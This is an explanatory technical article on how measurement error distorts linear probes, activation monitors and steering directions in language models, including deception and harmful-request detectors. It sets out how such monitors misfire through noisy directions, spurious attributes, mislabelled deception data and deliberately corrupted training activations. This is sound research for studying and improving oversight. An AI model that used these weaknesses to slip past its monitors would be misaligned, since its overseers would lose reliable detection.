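# How errors in probes distort activation monitors and steering along concept directions

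## What are concept directions, and where can error enter?

A concept direction is a vector in a language model's internal activation space that researchers take to represent a concept, such as truth, deception or harmful intent. They estimate the direction from labelled examples, and can then use it to detect the concept in new text or to push the model's behaviour towards or away from the concept. A detector of this kind is called a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind runs on user-facing versions of its Gemini model to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are attractive mainly because they add very little cost, since the model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer. Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost.

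A probe is also a measuring instrument, and like any instrument's, its measurements contain errors. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have had a mathematical theory of how such errors affect the conclusions drawn from measurements, and much of it applies to probes.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which has several thousand entries in current models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use the most common version, the residual-stream vector. It is the sum of the vector with which the token enters the model and the outputs of all the blocks of computation up to and including the chosen layer. To get one vector for a whole passage, researchers take the last token's activation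 or average over the tokens.

Researchers look for directions in this space because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. In the classic example from word vectors, "queen" minus "king" roughly equals "woman" minus "man". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, separated three meanings of the hypothesis: word pairs that differ by the same concept all differ along one shared line, a linear function of the activation predicts the concept, or adding a vector changes the concept while leaving other concepts unchanged. They proved that these three notions correspond under a suitable definition of angle and length. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the proof covers only the model's last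 layer.

The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. The survey lists language models that represent the days of the week in a circle, and others that represent the numbers in two-digit addition along a spiral. The weak form, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but doesn't guarantee that the next concept someone wants to detect is one. Lee and colleagues argue that the claim is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples is a small model that other researchers trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling whether a stone was black or white, but reached 99% at telling whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. So the chosen concept can fit the model poorly even without any noise.

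To estimate a direction for deception, a researcher first needs deceptive and non-deceptive texts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, cut the last five words from each of 306 true facts and presented the rest as the reply of an assistant instructed to be either honest or deceptive. The truncated fact is the same in both versions, so differences between the activations at its words should come from the instruction.

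The simplest estimate is the mean difference,

Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones. Logistic regression is the main alternative. It searches for weights w and an offset b such that σ(w·h + b) matches the labels as well as possible, where h is the activation and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weight vector w is then the direction.

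Difference in means and logistic regression do not estimate quite the same direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) gives the intuition. Suppose the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not at right angles. If the unrelated feature varies equally in true and false statements, it cancels in the mean difference. Logistic regression instead tilts away from the unrelated feature, because variation in that feature adds noise to the score. The tilt improves classification but moves the direction away from the truth direction. When both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the direction that classifies best is the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the mean difference. Logistic regression approaches this direction as data accumulate. The two estimates can therefore disagree even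 with unlimited perfect data, which is one reason the best direction for detection need not be the best for steering.

### One direction, three uses

A monitor computes the probe score v·h, the dot product of the estimated direction v and the activation h, and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. In the simplest design that Kramár and colleagues describe, the score is this dot product averaged over all tokens in the prompt, and a flag can trigger a safeguard in place of the normal reply.

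Steering replaces h with h + αv while the model is running, where the coefficient α sets the strength of the push. Vectors from different methods have different lengths, so the same α can produce pushes of very different sizes. Bajwa and Poesio correct for this by scaling each direction so that a coefficient of +1 moves the average negative activation onto the average positive one. Steering also has side effects, which Sadeghi and Becker measure by how much the push changes the model's next-word predictions on sentences unrelated to the concept.

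Erasure removes the component of h along v, replacing h with h − (v·h)v when v has length 1. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Projecting out the true mean difference meets this condition because it removes the whole gap between the means. Their method meets it with the smallest possible average change to the activations, which generally requires an oblique projection instead of an orthogonal one.

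An error in v makes a monitor miss some positives and flag some negatives. In steering, it directs part of the push toward something other than the concept. In erasure, it leaves some of the concept behind and removes information that should have stayed.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

The standard measures are easiest to see in counts. The numbers below are invented: 1,000 conversations, of which 100 contain deception.

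| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 76 | 24 | 100 |
| Not deceptive | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 166 | 834 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of conversations that are deceptive, here 10%. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of deceptive conversations that the probe flags, here 76%. The false positive rate is the share of honest conversations that it flags, 90 out of 900 or 10%, and specificity is one minus that rate, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are deceptive, 76 out of 166 or 46%. Accuracy is the share of all conversations that the probe classifies correctly, here 88.6%, which is lower than the 90% accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything.

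Each threshold produces a different table. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Bajwa and Poesio prefer it to accuracy for this reason. Logistic regression centres its scores at zero but the raw mean difference does not, so no single threshold is fair to both methods.

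Reliability is a different sort of quantity, because it concerns the consistency of a score and not its agreement with labels. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, set it out for numbers that researchers compute from trained models. Measure the same item several times under conditions that should make no difference, such as a reworded prompt. Each reading is a target value, which is the item's long-run average, plus noise. If the target values have variance τ² across items and the noise has variance σ², then

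reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Averaging K independent readings divides the noise variance by K, so a reliability of 0.5 rises to 0.67 with two readings and 0.8 with four. When reliability is low, noise pulls the score's estimated associations toward zero, which is called attenuation. But a highly reliable score can still be inaccurate, like bathroom scales that always read five kilos too heavy.

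### Four sources of error

Some of the training labels may be wrong, which is a serious problem for deception in particular. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that anyone can label with confidence. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice may be responding by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A model told to play a liar may simply be writing fiction. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case an apparent lie is better described as honest.

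The damage from wrong labels depends on the pattern of the mistakes. If there are equally many positives and negatives, and a random fraction ε of each class is mislabelled, the expected difference in means shrinks from Δμ to (1 − 2ε)Δμ but points the same way. If the mistakes fall on one kind of case, such as role-play, the direction turns towards whatever distinguishes role-play. Wrong labels also make checks on the probe unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes on 113 datasets and randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. They could not use their normal procedure for picking the best probe in that test, because the data for picking it had the same corrupted labels.

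Even with correct labels, there may be too few examples. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and the average of a handful of texts also reflects whatever else those texts happen to share. A direction built from so few texts can classify new ones well and still change substantially when it is rebuilt from different examples. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., 2026) built mean-difference directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from synthetic stories. With eight stories on each side, the directions classified new stories with a median AUROC between 0.81 and 0.93, depending on the model. But two directions for the same concept, built from separate sets of eight, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles.

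Even a perfect direction gives a noisy score for each input, because word choice, length and subject all move the activation a little. Psychology researchers see similar noise when they score people's writing by projecting it onto an axis in an embedding space, the same operation that a linear probe performs. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (2026) reports split-half reliabilities, which compare scores from two halves of the same material. On one depression axis, reliability was 0.89 when people picked out words but only 0.21 when they wrote free text. The axis was the same in both cases, so the drop came from the response format alone.

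Finally, the score may respond to the wrong attribute. Park and colleagues note that if the French text in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could pick up gender as well. The same contamination affects steering vectors, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) attributes it to other factors that co-occur with the concept in a finite dataset. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows why ordinary testing can miss it completely. Klein's example compares the scores T and T + αN, where T is the target concept, N is a nuisance attribute, each is either 0 or 1, and α is between 0 and 1. With T + αN, every positive still scores at least 1 and every negative scores at most α. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of exactly 1, but only T + αN changes when N changes and T does not. Klein treats this as a question of construct validity,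 which in measurement theory means whether a score supports the interpretation people give it.

Errors also differ in whether they average out. Random error varies from one reading to the next, so averaging more readings reduces it. Systematic error shifts every reading the same way, and more readings only make the wrong answer more precise. A random error can become systematic. The error from an unlucky training sample is random because a different sample would have produced a different error, but once a developer deploys the resulting direction, the same error affects every input.

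Prompt wording is a similar source of error. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports on directions for evaluation awareness, which is whether a model registers that it is in a test. Directions from two different wordings of the concept agreed far less than directions from the same wording on separate halves of the items. In every model family studied, the correlation between the evaluation-awareness score and model size changed sign depending on the wording. Researchers can treat this variation as noise if they average over many wordings, but current practice is to use a single wording, which introduces a bias of unknown size.

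### A simple model of a probe score

Much of the theory needs only one equation:

S = dX + u.

Here X is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, S is the probe score, and u is noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The separation d is the difference between the classes' mean scores, measured in within-class standard deviations. Any linear score can be put in this form by subtracting the mean score of the negatives and dividing by the within-class standard deviation. For a direction w, a difference in class means Δμ, and a within-class covariance Σ, the separation is d = w·Δμ / √(wᵀΣw).

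The model assumes that the concept is either present or absent, that the spread is the same in both classes, and that the noise is unrelated to X and to anything else the analyst wants to study. For exact error rates, u also has to follow a normal distribution. The false positive rate at threshold t is then 1 − Φ(t), recall is Φ(d − t), and AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The table of counts above corresponds to d = 2 and t = 1.28, with an AUROC of 0.92.

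Reliability follows too. With prevalence p, the variance that comes from true differences is d²p(1 − p), so

reliability = d²p(1 − p) / (1 + d²p(1 − p)).

At d = 2, reliability is 0.50 when half of the inputs are positive, 0.26 when 10% are, and 0.04 when 1% are. The same probe, with the same AUROC, is much less reliable when the concept is rare, because there are fewer true differences between inputs and noise therefore accounts for more of the variation in scores.

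Perhaps the most questionable assumption is that all spread within a class is noise. Many researchers interpret the size of the score as the strength of the concept, which *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) describes as part of the linear representation hypothesis. On that view, an elaborate fraud should score higher than a white lie, but the simple model would count this meaningful difference as error and so understate the score's reliability. The assumption seems tolerable when the question is whether deception occurred at all, but much less so for concepts that vary by degree, such as how high the stakes of a conversation are.

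Under this model, probes with very different errors can have the same AUROC. Suppose four probes each have an AUROC of 0.80 on a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The first has correct labels and the best available direction, but its scores are noisy, with d = 1.19. The second ranks every input perfectly, but one in five test examples is mislabeled. The third has a direction 60 degrees away from one that would reach 0.95, assuming that activations vary equally in all directions within a class. The fourth responds only to a different attribute that matches the concept in 80% of cases. These examples are calculated rather than experimental, but they show that AUROC alone cannot distinguish a flawless probe like the second from one that measures something else, like the fourth.

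Distinguishing these errors takes a different kind of extra data for each. Careful relabelling would raise the perfect probe's AUROC to 1. Refitting on fresh examples would reveal the misaligned direction, because the new direction would be different. Scoring several paraphrases of each input would show how much wording alone changes the score. The most direct test for a probe that responds to the wrong attribute is to change only that attribute in the text and see whether the score moves. Klein did this with restaurant reviews, using probes for service quality whose training data tied good service to good food. In one model, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service, depending on the probe, although the probes had statistically equivalent AUROC.

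## How far off can a direction be when its probe classifies well?

A direction built from a few texts can point about 50 degrees away from the one that unlimited texts of the same kind would give, while its probe still ranks more than 80% of new positive–negative pairs correctly. Pointing the right way needs more data than classifying well. Most of this gap follows from simple algebra for the mean difference, and recent experiments can be used to check it.

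### The sampling error of a mean difference

Suppose a researcher averages the activations of n positive and n negative texts. The estimated direction is v = Δμ + e, where Δμ is the difference in means over unlimited texts of the same kind, and e is the error that comes from the particular texts in the sample. Averaging n independent texts divides the variance of every entry by n, and the variances of the two averages add up. The expected squared length of e is therefore

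N = (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋) / n,

where tr Σ₊, the trace of the covariance matrix, is the sum of the variances of all the entries of a positive text's activation, and tr Σ₋ is the same for negative texts. Doubling the number of texts halves N.

Now take two estimates from separate sets of texts. Their errors are unrelated, so the dot product of the two estimates averages ‖Δμ‖², the squared length of the true difference. The squared length of each estimate averages ‖Δμ‖² + N. When activations vary in many directions, the actual values tend to stay close to these averages, so

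cosine between two estimates ≈ ‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + N).

If we compare one estimate with the truth instead, error inflates only one of the two lengths, and

cosine between one estimate and the truth ≈ √(‖Δμ‖² / (‖Δμ‖² + N)).

With q = N/‖Δμ‖² for the ratio of noise to signal, these are 1/(1 + q) and 1/√(1 + q).

Researchers can't compare an estimate with the true direction, because nobody has access to it, but they can measure the cosine between two estimates. This cosine has the same form as a reliability, which is true variation divided by true variation plus noise. Its square root gives each estimate's cosine with the true direction. If two estimates have a cosine of 0.43, for example, each has a cosine of 0.66 with the true direction, an angle of 49 degrees. The estimates differ more from each other than either does from the true direction because each has its own error.

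"Truth" here means only the mean difference for texts of that kind, which could still represent the concept poorly.

### Why the probe can classify well anyway

The simplest case to analyse is when each of an activation's D entries varies within a class with the same variance σ², independently of the others. Let d₀ = ‖Δμ‖/σ be the separation between the classes along the true direction. Then q = 2D/(n·d₀²), and the separation along the estimated direction is d₀ times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The figures below are calculated for D = 4,000 and d₀ = 6, assuming normally distributed scores.

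| Texts per side | Cosine between two estimates | Cosine with the truth | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.991 |
| 400 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| 1,600 | 0.88 | 0.94 | above 0.9999 |

With 100 texts per side, more than two thirds of the estimate's squared length is error. But in 4,000 dimensions a random error is almost at right angles to Δμ, so it barely changes the gap between the two classes' average scores. Its effect is to widen the spread of scores within each class, which in this example becomes 1.8 times as large relative to the gap. Because the classes start six standard deviations apart, the probe still separates them well. AUROC is also close to its maximum by then, so a more accurate direction would barely raise it.

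Real activations vary much more along some directions than others. An error along a direction in which activations hardly vary rotates v but adds little noise to the scores, while an error along a highly variable direction substantially worsens classification. AUROC therefore reflects only some of the error that lowers the cosine.

Quantities computed from the direction itself may therefore be much less stable than the probe's accuracy. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify parts of speech in a small language model. They measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much more strongly the gradients of the model's training loss concentrated in the probes' directions than in random ones. Training the probes on a quarter of the data lowered their median accuracy only from 0.82 to 0.80 but raised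 the peak of this measure by 73%. With 1/64 of the data, accuracy fell to 0.72 and the peak roughly tripled.

To correct for this, they subtracted the same measure for a control probe trained on random labels for each word. The difference stayed within about 14% of its original value at every data size, at least for the median of the three layers they tested. This seems to work because a shortage of data affects both probes similarly.

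### Checking the formula against 1,036 concepts

The Feature Stories dataset of Scherbakov and colleagues is large enough for a serious test. For each pair of opposed concepts, two language models wrote stories in five languages and ten genres. Each model first generated a setup, then wrote two stories from it, one for each concept. Ten setups for every combination of model, language and genre give 1,000 stories per concept, or about two million in total, for roughly $500. The team averaged each story's activations, skipping the first 50 tokens, and took the difference in means between the two concepts.

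Across three models, the eight-story directions had a median AUROC of 0.81–0.93 but agreement of only 0.39–0.47. By the square-root rule, they were typically 47 to 51 degrees from the true direction. With 128 stories per side, AUROC rose to 0.985–0.997 and agreement to 0.91–0.93, which puts the typical direction about 15 to 18 degrees away.

The formula can be used to extrapolate from the eight-story figures alone. An agreement of 0.39 means q = 1.56, and going from 8 to 128 stories divides q by 16. The table compares the predictions with the measurements.

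| Stories per side | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.911–0.934 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 250 | 0.952–0.965 | 0.988–0.990 |
| 500 | 0.976–0.982 | 0.994–0.995 |

The prediction is very accurate at 128 stories. At 250 and 500 it is too pessimistic, because the remaining noise is only about a quarter of what the formula gives.

A difference in sampling probably explains why the formula's prediction was off. For the measurements at 8 and 128 stories, Scherbakov and colleagues drew the two sides independently. For 250 and 500, they paired each story with its counterpart from the same setup. Matched stories share a language, a genre and a cast of characters, so the effects of these on the activations largely cancel when one side is subtracted from the other. With independent draws, one side may contain more Russian diaries than the other, and the direction then partly represents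 Russian diaries. Within the matched samples, the formula correctly predicts that going from 250 to 500 stories raises agreement from 0.988–0.990 to 0.994–0.995.

If pairing helped small samples to the same degree, eight matched pairs would give an agreement of about 0.73–0.76 instead of 0.39–0.47. This extrapolation suggests that pairing improves agreement about as much as quadrupling the number of stories.

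The eight-story results also show that the noise is far from evenly spread. If it were spread evenly over 4,000 dimensions, an agreement of 0.39–0.47 would imply a separation of 16 to 20 standard deviations and an AUROC indistinguishable from 1. The measured AUROC of 0.81–0.93 corresponds to a separation of only 1.2 to 2.1 standard deviations. A rough calculation that also uses the AUROC at 128 stories suggests the noise is equivalent to noise spread evenly over a few dozen directions, which is roughly what a mixture of five languages and ten genres would produce. The gap between the probe's classification performance and the accuracy of its direction is therefore large, but smaller than it would be if the noise were spread evenly over thousands of dimensions.

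Concepts also differ widely around these medians. Directions converge more slowly when the stories on the two sides use similar words, and word frequencies alone predict the ranking of concepts by convergence speed fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.59–0.65). Two of the pairs that safety researchers most want to monitor, truthfulness versus lying and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralization, are in the slowest 5% in all three models. A lie and a true statement can use nearly the same words, so ‖Δμ‖ is presumably small compared with the noise.

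A small pilot can give some warning that a direction will reproduce poorly. Across the 1,036 pairs, AUROC with eight stories had a rank correlation of 0.77–0.82 with how well the direction reproduced in samples of 250. With 128 stories, the correlation was only 0.49–0.66, because nearly every probe classified almost perfectly.

### Agreement that comes from shared examples

The formula for two estimates requires separate samples. If the samples overlap, they share some error, and the agreement looks better than it should.

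*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors built from random subsets of activation pairs with a reference vector built from 500 pairs. For most datasets the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150, and the author concludes that about 150 pairs are enough. But the reference includes the subset, which raises the cosine. With 100 of the 500 pairs, the expected cosine would be about 0.45 even if the data contained no signal. Under a simple model that corrects for this overlap, a cosine of 0.9 with the reference corresponds to only 0.76 between two independent vectors built from 100 pairs each, and 0.95 at 150 pairs corresponds to 0.86. Those directions are usable for many purposes, but they are less stable than the original cosines imply.

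Much of the theory on this subject concerns concept activation vectors, which are directions taken from a linear classifier that separates examples of a concept from random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of the direction falls in inverse proportion to the number of random examples. Their proofs cover logistic regression, the hinge loss used in support vector machines, and the mean difference, under mild technical conditions. In experiments with 10 to 300 random examples, the pattern held approximately for models of images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The mean difference gave the most stable directions for a given amount of computation.

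However, their theorem keeps the concept examples fixed and varies only the random ones. That matches common practice, because labelled concept examples are scarce. In one widely used image collection, a typical concept has about 50. Those 50 examples contribute an error of tr Σ₊/50, which adding random examples cannot reduce. If both classes vary equally, going from 50 random examples to unlimited ones only halves the total error. With that many random examples, repeated runs would agree almost perfectly, since they all share the error from the same 50 concept examples.

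Wenkmann and Garreau also found that adding random examples often stopped reducing the variance of the TCAV score, even though the direction kept getting more stable. People use this score to judge whether a concept matters for a classifier's decision. It is the share of a class's inputs for which a small push along the direction would raise the model's score for that class. They attribute the remaining variance to inputs whose sensitivity to the direction is zero or close to it, so that tiny changes flip its sign. Averaging the TCAV score over several independent runs reduces this variance, so with a fixed budget, one large run is better for a stable direction and several smaller runs are better for a stable score.

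Shared examples can also make the directions for different concepts look alike. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) examines emotion directions in a speech model, using recordings from ten speakers. About a third of the apparent similarity between two emotions came from using the same voices for both. When each half of the speakers was used to find its own set of directions, the two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, compared with 0.60 between anger and surprise. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, compared with 0.59 between happiness and surprise. Sadness was much more distinct, as the cosine between its two directions was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the closest other emotion.

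Using more than five speakers in each half would make the estimates more precise, but would probably leave anger and surprise close together and these margins narrow. Noise lowers both cosines. If the surprise direction is about as noisy as the anger direction, the underlying cosine between the two is roughly 0.60/0.65, or 0.92.

Scherbakov and colleagues ran a similar check on neighbouring concepts, with two safeguards. They measured the cosine between different concepts across halves of the stories, so that shared sampling noise could not raise it. And they corrected each concept's agreement with itself, because two halves of 500 stories are noisier than the full set of 1,000. The standard correction for this is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing. If two halves agree at r, doubling the sample halves q, and the expected agreement between two full-sized samples becomes

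2r / (1 + r).

An agreement of 0.994 between halves becomes 0.997. By the square-root rule, the full-sample direction is then about 3 degrees from the truth.

After the correction, each concept's distance to its nearest neighbour was more than 2.4 times the estimated directional noise in all three models. This held even for very close neighbours, such as warmth versus coldness and empathy versus indifference, which have a cosine of 0.943 in one model. Even such near-synonyms therefore have measurably different directions at this sample size. But anything that moves the score on one will usually move the score on the other, so a high warmth score could reflect empathy instead.

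### Differences that more examples do not remove

With a thousand stories per side, there is very little sampling error, so Scherbakov and colleagues could see what else changes a direction. They left out one language, genre or generator, built a direction from the remaining stories, and compared it with a direction built only from the stories they had left out.

| What differs between the two samples | Cosine between directions | AUROC on the omitted stories |
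|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.947–0.959 | 0.997–0.999 |
| Genre | 0.914–0.920 | 0.999–1.000 |
| Model that wrote the stories | 0.865–0.873 | 0.993–0.998 |

Sampling error explains little of this. Directions from two matched samples of 500 stories from a common pool agreed at 0.994–0.995, while directions from samples of 500 stories by different language models agreed at only about 0.87, an angle of roughly 30 degrees. Each model seems to have its own way of writing a deceptive character or a warm one, and part of that ends up in the direction. A probe trained on one model's stories still classifies the other's almost perfectly.

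Prompt format has a smaller effect. The team presented the same stories in five formats, including plain text, a user's message and the assistant's reply. The average cosine between directions from different formats ranged from about 0.90 to 0.98 across the three models. The concepts most sensitive to format concerned how a response is produced, such as verbosity or stating assumptions explicitly. A concept's sensitivity to format was almost uncorrelated with how quickly its direction converged.

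A split-half test can't detect any of these effects if both halves come from the same writer and use the same format, because the halves would share the same bias and agree. To expose the bias, a researcher has to split the data by the feature that might matter, as with the separate speakers in the emotion study.

### What wrong labels do to a direction

Random labelling mistakes shorten the expected mean difference without changing its direction. This is true both when the two error rates are equal, as shown earlier, and when they differ.

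Suppose that a fraction a of the texts labelled positive are really negative, and a fraction b of those labelled negative are really positive. If the mistakes are random within each true class, the mislabelled texts have the same average activation as the rest of their class. The expected difference between the two labelled groups is then

[(1 − a)μ₊ + aμ₋] − [(1 − b)μ₋ + bμ₊] = (1 − a − b)Δμ.

The Fisher discriminant keeps its direction too, because mixing the classes adds spread only along Δμ.

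In finite samples, random labelling mistakes still make the estimated direction less accurate. The signal shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so q grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a − b)². With 10% of the labels wrong on each side, 100 texts determine the direction about as well as 64 correctly labelled ones. At 20% they are equivalent to 36, at 30% to only 16, and at 50% they provide no information about the direction. Random mistakes are therefore often tolerable with plenty of data, but not with eight examples per side.

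Mistakes that depend on content are worse. Take equal numbers of honest and deceptive texts, and suppose annotators label a fraction ε of the honest ones as deceptive, all of them role-play. Let g be the difference between the average activation of these texts and that of all honest texts. Working out the two group means as before gives an expected difference of

Δμ/(1 + ε) + 2εg/(1 − ε²).

The direction now includes a component along g, which represents role-play. If g is at right angles to Δμ and twice as long, mislabelling 10% of the honest texts turns the direction by 24 degrees. More data with the same mistakes would only make the estimate of this wrong direction more precise.

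*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added a tight cluster of artificial activations, making up 30% of the training data. They moved the cluster outwards until the learned direction had turned by the angle they wanted. Steering tended to get worse as the angle grew. Directions computed from averages are vulnerable to this because even a minority of examples can shift a mean by any amount if they are far enough away.

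In the broadest test of how wrong labels affect probes, Kantamneni and colleagues randomly flipped training labels and tested the resulting probes on correct labels. They wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of many rarely active features, would make probes more robust. On average, they found no meaningful improvement over ordinary logistic regression at any noise level. But in theory random flips don't change the expected direction, so the test can't settle how human annotators' mistakes affect probes.

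Kantamneni and colleagues found some evidence of natural labeling mistakes in CoLA, an established dataset of English sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Their probes correctly classified many sentences as ungrammatical that were labeled grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". They then asked three language models to judge 1,000 sentences, and the majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. An earlier check with human judges had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be mistakes by the language models.

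A logistic regression probe trained on the original labels agreed with the majority vote about as often as those labels did. But on the sentences where vote and label disagreed, it did considerably worse than a classifier using a single sparse-autoencoder feature that responds to ungrammatical text. If the labelling mistakes had been random, those sentences would have been no harder than any others for a probe that hadn't seen them in training. The result suggests that the mistakes follow a pattern and that the probe partly learned it, although the disputed sentences may instead be borderline cases. Either way, a test set with the original labels would have counted the probe as correct when it repeated the annotators' mistakes.

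## When does a noisy probe score understate a relationship?

When a researcher uses a probe score as a predictor, random noise in the score makes the concept look less strongly related to other variables than it is. This understatement is much larger when the concept is rare. Random noise can be harmless when the score is the outcome. Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because they can exaggerate or even reverse a relationship. Numbers below that aren't attributed to a study are calculated from the simple model S = dX + u.

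### Scores as predictors

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more often users complain about deceptive conversations than about honest ones. The true difference in complaint rates is β. Without true labels, the researcher fits a straight line that predicts complaints from the probe score. Dividing the score by d makes one unit equal to the gap between the average scores of honest and deceptive conversations, so the slope can be compared with β. The rescaled score is X + u/d.

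The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of predictor and outcome divided by the variance of the predictor. If the noise has nothing to do with complaints, the covariance is still β·Var(X). But the noise adds 1/d² to the variance, so

slope = β·Var(X) / (Var(X) + 1/d²) = β × reliability.

The probe with d = 2 has a reliability of 0.5 in balanced data and about 0.04 at 1% prevalence. A true difference of 20 points in complaint rates therefore appears as 10 points in balanced data and less than 1 point at 1% prevalence, even though the probe's AUROC is 0.92 in both.

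Collecting more data doesn't remove this bias. *Berkson Error* (Arslan, 2026) simulated 1,000 datasets with a true slope of 0.8 and a reliability of about 0.67. The average estimate was 0.54, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained 0.8. A more flexible model doesn't remove it either. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2026) trained a neural network on inputs with as much noise as signal, and the network's predictions rose only half as fast as the true values, as with linear regression.

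Two common choices change how much noise shrinks the estimated slope. Many researchers standardise scores to have a standard deviation of 1. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2026) shows that the slope is then multiplied by the square root of the reliability, rather than by the reliability itself, because standardising also rescales the noise. Adding control variables makes the attenuation worse, because the controls account for some of the true variation in the concept but none of the noise. For unstandardised scores with a reliability of 0.5, controls that explain half of the true variation lower the factor from 1/2 to 1/3.

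Correlations suffer from noise in both variables:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works through an example of whether a product change's effect on an automated evaluation predicts its effect on users. The true squared correlation is 0.6, but reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 reduce the observed value to 0.24. A weak observed correlation can also reflect a weak relationship. Schultzberg analysed 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy, where the reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.74, and the squared correlation was only 0.023 even after correcting for noise.

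A probe score's reliability depends on what the researcher is comparing. A score can separate conversations well and still be a poor way to compare models. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, the evaluation-awareness study described earlier, differences between models made up only a small share of the variance in the scores. That alone could make the correlation between the score and model size weak.

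### Flags as predictors and as outcomes

Many monitors record only whether a score crossed the threshold. Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026) point out in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* that errors in such yes-or-no labels can't be independent of the truth, because a wrong 1 must really be a 0 and vice versa. These labels therefore need different formulas from the scores themselves.

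Take the flag as a predictor first. The flagged conversations are a mixture of deceptive and honest ones, and the deceptive share is the precision. Among unflagged conversations, the honest share is called the negative predictive value. If the probe's mistakes are unrelated to complaints, subtracting the complaint rates of the two mixtures gives

flagged − unflagged = (precision + negative predictive value − 1) × β.

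In the table of counts from the first section, precision is 0.46 and the negative predictive value is 0.97 (810/834), so the factor is 0.43.

Even a highly accurate probe can substantially understate a relationship when the concept is rare. Suppose the concept is present in 1% of inputs, and a probe catches every case but also flags 1% of the inputs without the concept. The probe is right 99% of the time, but about half of its flags are wrong, which shrinks the estimated relationship by about half.

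Now take the flag as an outcome, for example to test whether steering reduces deception. If the true rate of deception is π, the share of flagged conversations is

recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π),

an identity that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses for language models that grade outputs. Subtracting one group from another, the difference shrinks by recall minus the false positive rate. With a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, suppose steering cuts deception from 60% to 20%. The flag rate falls from 52% to 24%, so a 40-point effect appears as 28 points.

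The table compares these factors for the probe with d = 2, using a flag with a recall of 0.76 and a false positive rate of 0.10.

| What the analyst estimates | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope on the score | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with the score | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Difference between flagged and unflagged | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| Difference in flag rates between groups | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

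Only the last row doesn't depend on prevalence, so when the concept is rare, flags are more useful for comparing two groups than for predicting another variable.

When a concept is rare, a strict threshold can raise a probe score's correlation with the true labels, even though thresholding usually discards information. At 1% prevalence, raising the threshold from 1.28 to 2.5 cuts recall to 31% and the false positive rate to 0.6%. The thresholded score then has a correlation of 0.31 with the true labels, compared with 0.20 for the raw score. The raw score does worse because a linear fit gives too much weight to score differences among the many negatives, and those differences are all noise in this model.

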